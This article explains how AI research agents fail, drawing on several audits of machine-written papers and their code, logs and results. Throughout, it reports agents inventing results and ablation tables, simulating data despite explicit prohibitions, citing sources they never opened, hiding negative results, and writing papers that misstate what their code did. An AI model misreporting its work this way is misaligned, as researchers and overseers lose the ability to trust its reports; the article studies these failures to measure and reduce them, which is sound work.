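# Why AI systems overstate results, miss prior work and write faulty experiment code when they do research

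## What are AI research systems, and how do they fail?

AI research systems are programs that do scientific research with little human help. Given a topic, a system proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for an experiment, analyses the results and drafts a paper. Most of this work has been in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. The papers look much like ordinary conference papers, but people who check them against the code and data keep finding the same errors: conclusions that the experiments do not support, earlier work that the system missed, code that tests something other than what the paper describes, and minor results presented as important.

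### Models, harnesses and agents

Each system is built around a language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of language models. A language model cannot do research on its own. It answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary by the AI company Hugging Face.

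A research agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools to search, write and run code, and draft a paper. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools and files and runs it in a loop. When the model writes a request to run a script, the harness runs the script, puts the output into the model's next prompt and calls the model again. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a system autonomous if the system, not a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of research.

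Testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An error rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another harness. Anthropic also warns that mistakes compound when an agent works over many turns. For example, a wrong value in a results file can lead to a wrong bar in a chart, and then to a wrong sentence in the abstract.

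Tracing such a mistake to its source requires the run record, which is everything the agent leaves behind, including code, logs, result files, drafts and the list of its actions. Outsiders often get only part of it. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 came with public code, but only nine came with execution traces or random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices and let someone else repeat a run.

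### One run, from idea to self-review

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in August 2024, is a convenient example because its developers published the code and described every stage. Later systems differ in many details but follow much the same steps.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a person first supplies a template containing a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, a plotting script and an empty paper layout. The model then proposes ideas, writes an experiment plan for each, and scores each for interest, feasibility and novelty. For the novelty check, the model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and drops ideas that look too similar to published work it finds.

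For the experiments, a coding assistant called Aider, which also runs on a language model, edits the template. If the script crashes or runs too long, the harness sends back the error and Aider tries again, up to four times. When an experiment finishes, Aider receives the results, writes notes in the style of a lab journal and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.

Aider uses those notes and the plots to fill in the paper's layout section by section. The model then gets 20 rounds of searching for papers to cite. The experiments are over by then, so finding an earlier paper can change the reference list but not the experiment.

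The last step is self-review, in which a second agent scores the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent reads the text of the PDF but cannot see the figures. Judging a paper from its text alone is called manuscript-only review. A reviewer working this way cannot tell when the code does something other than what the text describes.

### Four failures

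The errors that matter here fall under four headings.

- Overclaiming: stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence supports. Fabrication goes further and means reporting a result, experiment or reference that never existed.
- Missed prior work: presenting an idea as new, or leaving out the papers it should answer to, because the system did not find or did not recognise what others had published.
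- Faulty experiment code: code that crashes, or code that runs but does not test the stated idea. If the paper describes a method, setting or experiment that the code does not carry out, that is a paper-code mismatch.
- Weak findings treated as important: building a paper around a result that may be perfectly true but is tiny, obvious or of no use to anyone.

A single run can contain all four failures, as in this invented example. An agent is given a small program that trains an image classifier and is told to make the classifier more accurate. It proposes giving extra weight in training to the images the classifier gets wrong, and calls this "struggle-weighted learning". A search for that phrase returns nothing, so the idea passes the novelty check, although researchers have long used the technique as "hard example mining". The agent then writes a function to compute the weights, but the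 training loop still calls the old, unweighted function. As a result, the "new" method and the baseline (the standard method it has to beat) are the same program with different random starts. The baseline gets 806 of 1,000 test images right and the "new" method gets 812. The agent concludes in its paper that struggle-weighted learning "consistently improves image recognition".

Nothing crashed, and the paper reads well. The invented name hid the earlier work. The agent missed the bug because the score happened to improve. If the score had dropped by six images instead, the agent might have looked for a reason. Even if the code were right, one comparison on one data set could not support the word "consistently".

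The fourth failure is that there was hardly any reason to write the paper. That would still be true if someone fixed the code, cited the older papers, got the same six images again and reported that result accurately.

### The AI Scientist and its independent test

These complaints reached a wide audience through the AI Scientist. Sakana presented it as the start of a new era in scientific discovery and said it could produce papers for less than $15 each. By early February 2025, the paper describing it had more than 100 citations, and the system's code repository had 8,900 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

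The developers were fairly open about the system's faults. Lu and colleagues closely checked one generated paper. The numbers in its main table matched the logs exactly, but the paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". It also named the wrong graphics processors, because the agent had no way of knowing which ones were used. An early version of the instructions told the system always to include ablation studies, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up the whole table of ablation results. The developers changed the instruction to ask only for results the system had observed, and they advised readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

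The AI Scientist still needed a test by outsiders, which Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) published in February 2025 as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a topic they knew well, how to cut the energy use of recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). Their template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings. They gave the system two seed ideas, neither really new, and it generated ten more.

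The novelty check labelled all twelve ideas as new, including micro-batching, a well-known technique that updates a model after each small group of training examples. It also passed a seed idea, e-fold cross-validation, even though Beel's own group had recently published papers on it under that exact name and Semantic Scholar listed them. The system later wrote a paper on the idea without citing those papers. Beel and colleagues grant that some of the ideas may have been new within recommender systems, and in earlier trials they saw the check reject a few. Still, the developers' own figures suggest that the check is permissive. Across their three templates, it passed 136 of 154 ideas with GPT-4o and 146 of 154 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

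Five of the twelve experiments (42%) never ran successfully because of coding errors, and the system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 15% to 72%. The figure is in line with the developers' own tests with GPT-4o, in which 69 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check made it through the experiments.

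Faulty code that ran could be worse than code that failed to run, because someone might believe its results. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by splitting the data into k parts and testing on each part in turn. The e-fold version saves energy by stopping after fewer parts, so at best it gives a similar estimate. The system's plan was to try stopping after two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time and never re-ran the k-fold baseline. In the results, e-fold outperformed k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call impossible by design. Neither the coding step nor the writing step detected the error.

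Seven experiments led to papers. The median paper cited five works, and only five of the 34 citations across all seven papers were from 2020 or later. One paper contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four of the seven had wrong or hallucinated numbers, in the experiment settings as well as the scores. Beel and colleagues count wrong and hallucinated numbers together, so these four papers did not necessarily all contain invented data.

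The best example of overclaiming from a weak finding is a paper that presented an algorithm as energy-efficient. Training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, and memory use rose. The paper did not test whether the one-second difference was more than noise or discuss the extra memory.

The system's review of its own papers recommended rejecting all seven, but it missed the flawed results and missing sections. A common objection was the use of a single small data set, which the evaluators had chosen. Beel and colleagues also ran the review step on ten human-written papers, five that a conference had accepted and five that it had rejected. The review step rejected nine, including four of the accepted ones. Because it rejects nearly everything, its rejection of a paper is very weak evidence that the paper is bad.

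Beel and colleagues were still impressed. A paper cost about $6 in model fees and took three and a half hours of human work, and they thought a hurried instructor might well pass one as coursework. They compared the quality to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". The developers had made a kinder comparison, to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works. Both descriptions could be fair, since the developers were describing a paper they had selected, written with a different model, while Beel and colleagues were describing everything their run produced.

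These results are now dated. The 42% figure comes from one 2024 system, tested with one model, one template and one data set, so it is a poor guide to how often a current agent's code crashes.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that needs no human-written template. It explores many versions of an experiment in parallel and repeatedly tries to debug those that fail. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of three papers the system produced scored well enough for acceptance at a 2025 workshop of the ICLR conference that took 70% of submissions. But people had picked out the most promising outputs along the way, and the team withdrew the paper as planned.

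By 2026, agents had much less trouble getting code to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both submissions, citing unprincipled choices of data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Working code also doesn't guarantee an accurate paper. On *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, only 21 of 135 agent-written papers passed every check of research integrity, such as whether the reported values trace back to recorded outputs.

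## How often does each failure occur?

Three audits from 2026 measured how often particular failures occur. In one of them, *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed at least one integrity check. Graders in all three audits had the code, logs and result files as well as the paper. The write-up did not match those files in 38% to 72% of the work, depending on the audit. Individual agents varied much more, from no mismatches in 15 papers to a mismatch in all 15.

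### How the three audits worked

*Into the Unknown*, from October, used unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. They also set the criteria for a good follow-up.

Nine agents worked on all 15 problems. Two ran on OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol), four on Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), and three on open-weight models, which anyone can download (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the harness could relaunch it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds.

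The agents knew the rules in advance from their instructions, which required, for instance, that every number in the paper trace back to an entry in the logs. An AI judge, a language model called GPT-6 Astra, then went through each paper and its files and graded the paper against written criteria. It graded every paper four times, and a paper met a criterion only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

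The judge found a paper-code mismatch in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. A paper can appear in several of these groups. In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data (data reserved for the final test) while developing its method. Twenty-one papers contained misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the baseline's results. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as if the program had computed them.

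Some of these failures are less dramatic than their labels suggest. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's written reasons. In one typical case, the agent's paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. In another, the agent reported ten repeats of an experiment but had run nine. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found most of the unsupported numbers somewhere in the agent's files, so a number that contradicts the evidence isn't necessarily invented.

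AutoResearchEval, from August, is the largest of the audits. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into tasks. Each task described what the field had believed and what puzzle remained, but left out the paper's method and findings. Seventy tasks were open-ended and 30 had a numerical target, such as the best score people had achieved. Eight model-harness pairings each tried every task once, for 800 runs in all.

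Human experts read complete run records, noted what had gone wrong, and compiled a list of 45 failure patterns. An AI judge running on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs for these patterns. It could open the agent's files and run code, and it had to support every problem it reported with checkable evidence, such as a line in a log. On average, it found about 16 of the 45 patterns in each run.

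The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent noticed a serious flaw and left it in place. In 78.1% of runs, the agent overclaimed while concealing negative results. In 72.1%, the code departed from the stated method, and in 54.9%, the literature search was too shallow. In one such search, an agent estimating the carbon footprint of argan oil looked for the energy needed to press the oil, found nothing, and substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut without trying the standard databases.

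*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes ResearchArena, the oldest audit, in which people made the final judgments. The researchers gave three agents 13 topics in computer science and let them choose their own research questions. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Each agent made three attempts per topic and wrote 39 papers, for a total of 117. Two of the researchers then reviewed every paper alongside its code and results.

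The study found mismatches between the paper and the run record in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. These mismatches cover wrong results, wrong settings and components that the paper describes but the code lacks. The figures for fake references, which include references to real papers with the wrong authors or other wrong details, were 8%, 36% and 72% respectively.

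### The rates side by side

For each failure, the table shows the closest thing each audit counted. Percentages are out of all papers or runs in that audit, including those that passed.

| Failure | *Into the Unknown*, October, 135 papers | Fei and colleagues, August, 800 runs | Zhang and colleagues, May, 117 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | 16%: misleading comparisons or conclusions | 78.1%: overclaiming with concealed negative results | No separate count |
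| Fabrication | 50%: false claims of completed work | 15.6%: invented results; 39.0%: invented method steps or citations | 38%: fake or inaccurate references |
| Numbers that contradict the record | 63% | No separate count | Part of the mismatch figure below |
| Missed prior work | 47%: unmet requirements on literature or originality | 54.9%: shallow search; 1.9%: redundant discovery | No count |
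| Paper-code mismatch | 67% | 72.1%: code departs from the stated method | 38%: paper differs from the record in results or settings |
| Weak findings treated as important | No count | 52.4%: bugs or noise presented as insights | 50%: too little experimental evidence |

The rows for overclaiming and prior work need careful reading. The 1.9% rate for redundant discovery, which means reinventing something known or pursuing a trivial novelty, is probably too low, especially beside the 54.9% for shallow search. The judge could see from the logs that an agent had stopped searching early, but it had no search tools, so it could recognize an old idea only if it already knew the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left novelty out of their inspection because it is a matter of opinion, whereas a number can be checked against the results file.

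The last row fits least well, because neither audit directly measured whether anybody would care about the result. Noise presented as an insight is a false finding rather than a true one that hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as short of evidence if, for example, it used one small data set where a reader would expect several, or if it called itself a pilot study.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

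Averaging across a row to get an error rate for AI research would be a mistake, because the audits used different tasks and counted different things. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, took part in both *Into the Unknown* and AutoResearchEval. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions in 3 of the model's 15 papers (20%), while in AutoResearchEval the model overclaimed in 86 of 100 runs. Paper-code mismatch was more common in *Into the Unknown*, where it affected all 15 papers, compared with 63 of 100 runs in AutoResearchEval.

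The studies differ most obviously in their tasks. Agents in *Into the Unknown* had to follow a scientist's direction under long, specific requirements, which they could depart from in many ways. Agents in ResearchArena set their own plans and could pick something easy. Agents in AutoResearchEval started from a puzzle in a field such as battery chemistry or medicine, often without suitable data, so some simulated it.

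The audits also differ in what they counted. Two of them counted papers, while Fei and colleagues counted runs, at least a few of which ended before the agent had delivered anything. Those runs stay in the total and can count towards a pattern such as poor planning, but they can't count towards overclaiming because they produced no report.

The threshold for counting a failure matters at least as much. For *Into the Unknown*, people and an AI model wrote the criteria for each task before any agent started. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the failure rate was 5% on criteria about selective reporting and 52% on criteria that compared code with paper. The low figure could mean that these agents drew fairly modest conclusions, or that few of the criteria would have exposed an overclaim.

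AutoResearchEval instructed its judge to list 25 to 40 separate problems per run, with a minimum for each stage of the research. If the judge's report fell short, a checking program sent it back, and the next attempt had to contain at least five more problems. Runs that had failed in some simple way needed only 16 to 20. A grader with a quota like this will usually meet it, and some of the problems it lists will be small.

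Fei and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of three experts on 50 of the runs. The experts had also reported 85% of the patterns that the judge reported in those runs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), was 0.75 for the judge and 0.53 for a language model that only read the transcript in one go. But the experts used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement doesn't settle how serious a problem had to be to count. Fei and colleagues also didn't publish the agreement for each pattern, so the 78.1% figure for overclaiming could be more or less reliable than average.

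The human inspectors in ResearchArena had no quota, and they may well have missed some mismatches, because checking every setting in 117 papers against the code is slow work. That could partly explain why their mismatch rate is the lowest of the three, although they also looked at different agents doing different work.

Comparing agents within one audit is much safer than comparing them across audits, because agents in the same audit face the same tasks, thresholds and judge. If one agent has a mismatch rate of 5% and another has 77% in the same audit, the gap is informative even if a stricter judge would have raised both rates.

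### How strict grading lowers the pass rate

Only 21 of these papers (16%) passed, though the 135 papers met, on average, about 72% of the individual integrity criteria. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, so small failure rates on individual criteria add up to a low pass rate.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 criteria across the 135 papers, or about 17.6 per paper. If an agent has a 98% chance of meeting each criterion, and failing one makes it no more likely to fail another, its chance of meeting all the criteria for an average paper is 0.98^17.6, or about 70%. At 90% per criterion, the chance falls to about 16%. An agent needs about 96% per criterion to have an even chance of passing.

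The real results follow this pattern only roughly:

- GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of its criteria. The formula predicts ten passes in 15 papers, and it got 11.
- Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%. The formula predicts two or three passes, and it got four.
- GPT-5.6 Sol met 88.7%. The formula predicts about two passes, and it got six.

All three did better than the formula predicts, Sol by a wide margin, probably because failures are not independent. If an agent skips an experiment and then writes as though it had run it, that paper can fail several criteria while the agent's other papers are unaffected. This would also explain how Sol could pass more papers than Opus 5.5 while meeting slightly fewer criteria overall. But with only 15 papers each, the difference between six passes and four could easily be luck.

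The other six agents passed nothing under the strict rule. *Into the Unknown* also reports results under a more lenient rule, where a paper passes if it meets at least 90% of the criteria. This allows a typical paper one failure. Under the lenient rule, GPT-6 Astra rises to 13 passes, and Sol and Opus 5.5 rise to nine each. The other six agents still have none, because they failed between a third and almost half of their criteria.

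A paper can pass the integrity check and still be poor. The scientists had also specified which files and analyses each submission should contain and which scientific conditions it had to meet. Only one of the 135 submissions was complete, and none met all the scientific conditions. Even under the 90% rule, GPT-6 Astra reached the scientists' standard on only four of its 15 papers.

### A judge that was also a contestant

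GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers in *Into the Unknown*, including its own, and ranked first. This may have skewed the ranking, because language models can sometimes recognise their own writing and prefer it. Even without favouritism, a model may overlook the same errors when grading that it overlooked when writing.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. They kept the instructions, criteria and grading code the same but used Anthropic's harness. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers, and Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven of the other eight.

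Random variation explains little of this. Each judge usually gave the same verdict when it graded a paper again, and GPT-6 Astra changed its integrity verdict between gradings for only 11 of the 135 papers. The models seem to differ in how strict they are, so a benchmark's pass rate depends partly on which model is the judge. However, the sample of 30 deliberately included papers that had already passed, so it would be wrong to double the headline figure of 21 passes.

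The agents' ranking depended less on the choice of judge than the pass rate did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues grouped the agents by vendor and compared the share of integrity criteria that each group failed. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as judge, the shares were 3.5% for the OpenAI agents, 16.7% for the Anthropic agents and 27.6% for the open-weight ones. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as judge, they were 1.3%, 8.1% and 23.9%, so the OpenAI agents again failed the smallest share.

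This is fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not win only because it graded its own work, but it doesn't rule out bias. Opus 5.5 was also a contestant, and it failed the Anthropic agents on 8.6 percentage points fewer criteria than GPT-6 Astra had, compared with differences of 2.2 and 3.8 points for the other two groups. With 30 papers, a gap like that could be due to chance, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. The agents also differed in both harness and model, so any bias would be hard to attribute to the vendor.

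A check that uses no language model, and so should not favour OpenAI's agents, supports the same conclusion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to match each number in a paper to the right entry in the agent's result files. On average it traced 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The program misses about two thirds of the numbers that a person could trace, so the low figures do not mean that most of those numbers were wrong. It also processed only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers and seven of Sol's.

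The judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated Opus 5.5's papers about as honest as Sol's, but the program could trace only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 tends to get right, and skipped many of the others. They present this as a hypothesis because they read only 14 of the untraced numbers by hand.

Nobody has yet established which judge comes closer to a careful human on questions of integrity. For *Into the Unknown*, the scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them, and they agreed with the AI judge in all 41 cases on whether a paper had met its research goal. But they were asked about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality. They were not asked to check the numbers against the logs, which the integrity verdict mostly depends on.

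### What stronger models do better

Stronger models invent much less evidence. In AutoResearchEval, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 29 and Qwen3.7 Max in 36. All four ran in the same harness, Claude Code, so the difference very probably comes from the models. Invented method steps and citations followed a similar pattern, ranging from 14 runs for Opus 4.8 to 66 for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that ran in a different harness.

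Overclaiming varied little between systems, from 69 to 88 runs in 100. Opus 4.8 had the second-highest count, 86, even though it did so well on invented evidence. GPT-5 mini had the lowest count, but this is weak evidence of honesty. It gave up early in 44 of its runs, compared with seven for Opus 4.8, so it may have had fewer results to exaggerate.

Conclusions that the method did not support were about equally common across the eight systems, appearing in 72 to 81 of each system's runs. Shallow searching varied more, from 45 to 71 runs, but the stronger models did not clearly do better. Opus 4.8 searched shallowly in 58 runs and GLM-5.2 in 45.

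Fei and colleagues argue that better models are unlikely to fix this. To catch an unsupported claim, an agent only has to compare its report with files it wrote itself. All of these agents can already do that, but nothing in their setup required them to. On this view, the remedy is to enforce this check.

The October results seriously challenge that argument. In 15 papers, GPT-6 Astra had no mismatches between paper and code, no numbers that contradicted the evidence, and only one false claim of completed work. The number of papers with mismatches also fell across Anthropic's Opus models, from 15 for Opus 4.8 to 12 for Opus 5 and five for Opus 5.5. The judge found no misleading comparisons or conclusions in the papers by GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Opus 5.5. The strongest models in the August audit were older than these, so Fei and colleagues could not have seen the improvement.

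The task may explain part of this result. *Into the Unknown* spelled out what honest reporting required and gave the agents several chances to review their work, which is close to the enforced check that Fei and colleagues had in mind. But the six weaker agents had the same instructions and chances, and 80 of their 90 papers still contained mismatches. The newest models do seem better at keeping a paper consistent with its code, at least when told exactly what that involves. It is unknown whether they are also more restrained on open-ended tasks without such rules, because AutoResearchEval did not test any of them.

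On *Into the Unknown*, the open-weight agents also failed the requirements on literature and originality more often, in 34 of 45 papers compared with 29 of 90 for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. GPT-6 Astra failed them in only two of 15. The agents started with the key paper and a direction that an expert had chosen, so they would probably miss more earlier work if they had to search from scratch.

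More time and hardware do not explain the differences. Papers that passed the integrity check on *Into the Unknown* came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 hours for those that failed. This link disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent had written each paper, because the better agents were also faster. Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight much more powerful graphics processors instead of one and saw no consistent improvement in its papers.

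An agent can also have a low error rate because its aims are modest. In ResearchArena, Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code. Most of Codex's papers were small empirical studies, many of which it called pilots, while Kimi Code usually announced a new method. Codex therefore made fewer claims that could be false. It had by far the fewest mismatches and fake references, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, compared with 26% of Claude Code's. None of the three agents' 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

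## Are the wrong numbers in AI-written papers invented?

Most of the wrong numbers are probably not invented, at least in the one benchmark where people have traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 53 numbers that the files did not support, but 47 of those values appeared in the files as the result of something else. That looks more like misattribution than fabrication, although their method would miss some kinds of invented number. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, but it counted something different.

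### Three kinds of unsupported number

Suppose a paper reports 81.2% accuracy for a new method, but the agent's result files don't contain that figure for that method. The mismatch has three likely explanations, and each needs a different fix.

The agent may never have run the experiment, in which case the number is invented. Someone then has to run the experiment or delete the claim.

Or the agent may have run every experiment but copied the wrong entry, so that 81.2% is the baseline's accuracy. The right value is in the files, and correcting the paper is quick once somebody notices the error. To prevent this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents label their results clearly and have a program insert them into the paper instead of retyping them.

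The agent may also have calculated the number while writing, for example by averaging three saved scores, and not saved the calculation. The number could still be correct, in which case treating it as fraud would mean discarding a good result. Repeating the calculation and saving the script would fix the problem.

A real number attributed to the wrong method can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one. If a paper credits the new method with the baseline's score, for example, its main comparison is wrong. Whether the number was misattributed or invented matters more for fixing the agent than for deciding whether to believe the paper.

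### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, whose public release includes each agent's working files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 18 of the 135 papers, one of which contained no usable numbers. They considered only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and at least two significant digits. This leaves out whole numbers, so if a paper claimed ten repeats when the agent ran nine, they would not count the error.

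For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding sentence or table cell and the three entries in the result files that an automatic checker had ranked as the best matches. The annotator could open other files too, but could not see the checker's verdict. There were four possible labels:

- Traceable (158 numbers): a result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes.
- Wrong source (47): the value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, data set or statistic.
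- Not found (6): nothing in the available files supports the value.
- Not a claim (45): the number is a setting, such as a threshold, or the software extracted it by mistake.

Without the last group, 211 claims remain, and 53 of them (25%) are unsupported. The 25% is not an error rate for AI-written papers, because the researchers deliberately sampled extra numbers that the checker had matched with confidence, and most of those are right. To correct for this, they weighted each number by N/n, where the paper contained N numbers of that kind and they sampled n of them. If they took nine numbers from a group of 90, each of the nine counts as ten. With these weights, misattribution makes up 81% of the unsupported numbers, down from 89% in the raw count.

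Both percentages are rough. The raw share could be from about 77% to 96% based on sampling error alone, and the real uncertainty is larger because errors within one paper are often related. The sample also covers only one benchmark, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not claim that agents in general misattribute numbers more often than they invent them.

One annotator labelled every number. A second, also a member of the research team, labelled 48 of them without seeing the first annotator's choices. They agreed on 45, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This somewhat overstates their initial agreement, because the first annotator had changed four labels after an AI-assisted review found that they broke the written rules. Before the changes, kappa was 0.75. The changes were probably correct, since the second annotator had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases.

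To test consistency, the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, and gave the same label to only 15. All five changes were to "wrong source", which suggests that the study missed some misattributed numbers.

### How numbers end up in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe several recurring mix-ups, though they do not count how often each one occurred. The table gives their examples.

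| Mix-up | What the paper reported | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation given as a mean | An error of 0.045 for the new encoder, the part of a network that processes its input | 0.0453, the standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| Baseline's score given to the new method | A fidelity of 0.9992, where 1 is perfect | The final fidelity of the baseline run |
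| One seed given as an average | A mean error over three random seeds | The error for a single seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | 0.1437, the mean error for a version with a learned encoder |
| Setting given as a result | A score of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in the training configuration |
| Timing line given as a result | A multiplier of 1.57 for the extra quantum operations a method needs | A log line showing that one step took 1.57 seconds |

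Some of these mistakes would change a paper's conclusion. A standard deviation measures how much results vary, so a method with large but consistent errors would look very accurate if the agent reported the standard deviation as the method's error. Reporting one seed's result as an average hides the variation between seeds, and that result could be unusually good.

The timing line is much harder to explain than a mix-up between two fidelities in neighbouring files, because an agent would have to mistake a number of seconds for a count of quantum operations. The match is quite possibly a coincidence, which would leave the source of the paper's 1.57 unknown.

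### Matches that may be coincidences

Coincidental matches are a serious problem for this method because an agent's result files can contain thousands of numbers. While testing their checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured the problem by shifting 1,351 numbers from the papers by seven in the last decimal place, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example. About 88% of these deliberately wrong values still matched something in the agent's files. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented and had matched at the same rate, about 47 would have appeared in the files by coincidence, and 47 did appear there.

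This doesn't mean the agents invented the numbers. The shifted values lie very close to real results, so they probably match more easily than invented numbers would. In most of the published examples, the matching entry also measures the same kind of thing as the claim, and the researchers found matches to unrelated lines in only a few cases. Still, the "wrong source" label required only that the value occur somewhere else, not evidence that the agent had copied it from there, so some of the 47 could be invented.

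The six numbers labelled "not found" may not have been invented. Some were quoted from earlier publications, some seemed to be results that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved, and some had no candidate source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone cannot show that any of the six was fabricated.

Fei and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent comparing companies' ratings for environmental and social conduct reported Volkswagen's scores from six rating providers and cited a Volkswagen web page as its primary source. According to the logs, the agent never opened that page, so the citation is false. But the scores may have come from a search summary or the model's memory, and could be right.

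### Where the 80% figure comes from

*MLR-Bench* contains 201 research tasks based on machine-learning workshops, but the 80% figure comes from only ten of them. Chen and colleagues hand-picked the ten as suitable for testing experiments and gave them to one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

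Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified these cases by reading the agent's code and logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run the experiments. Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, detected fewer cases, but they did notice some impossible results, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The category "fabricated or invalidated" covers even placeholder data that an agent openly labelled as such.

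Chen and colleagues examined the logs of one invalid paper whose scores a human reviewer had found unrealistic. The agent had failed to get the experiment running, so it generated simulated results, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited synthetic results and fake data.

A second analysis in the same study is a little more reliable, because people checked the evidence for each problem that the AI judges flagged. It compared the team's own system, which used Claude Code for its experiments, with the AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten tasks. The team's system faked results in more than half of the tasks, and the AI Scientist-v2 did so in almost all of them. The checkers looked only at flagged problems, so they could remove false alarms but were unlikely to find fakes that the judges had missed.

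### Why the two findings don't conflict

Chen and colleagues counted tasks, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted individual numbers and asked what had gone wrong with the unsupported ones, so both findings could be true of the same papers. If ten papers each had 20 unsupported numbers, of which 16 were misattributed and four were invented, misattribution would account for 80% of the unsupported numbers, but every paper would contain an invented number.

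The two methods would also treat the same fake differently. If an agent can't run an experiment and writes simulated scores into a results file, Chen and colleagues' judges can see from the code that the scores are fake. An annotator following Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rules would find the scores in the file under the right label and mark them as traceable. Their method finds mistakes made between the results file and the paper, but the fakes in *MLR-Bench* were already in the results file.

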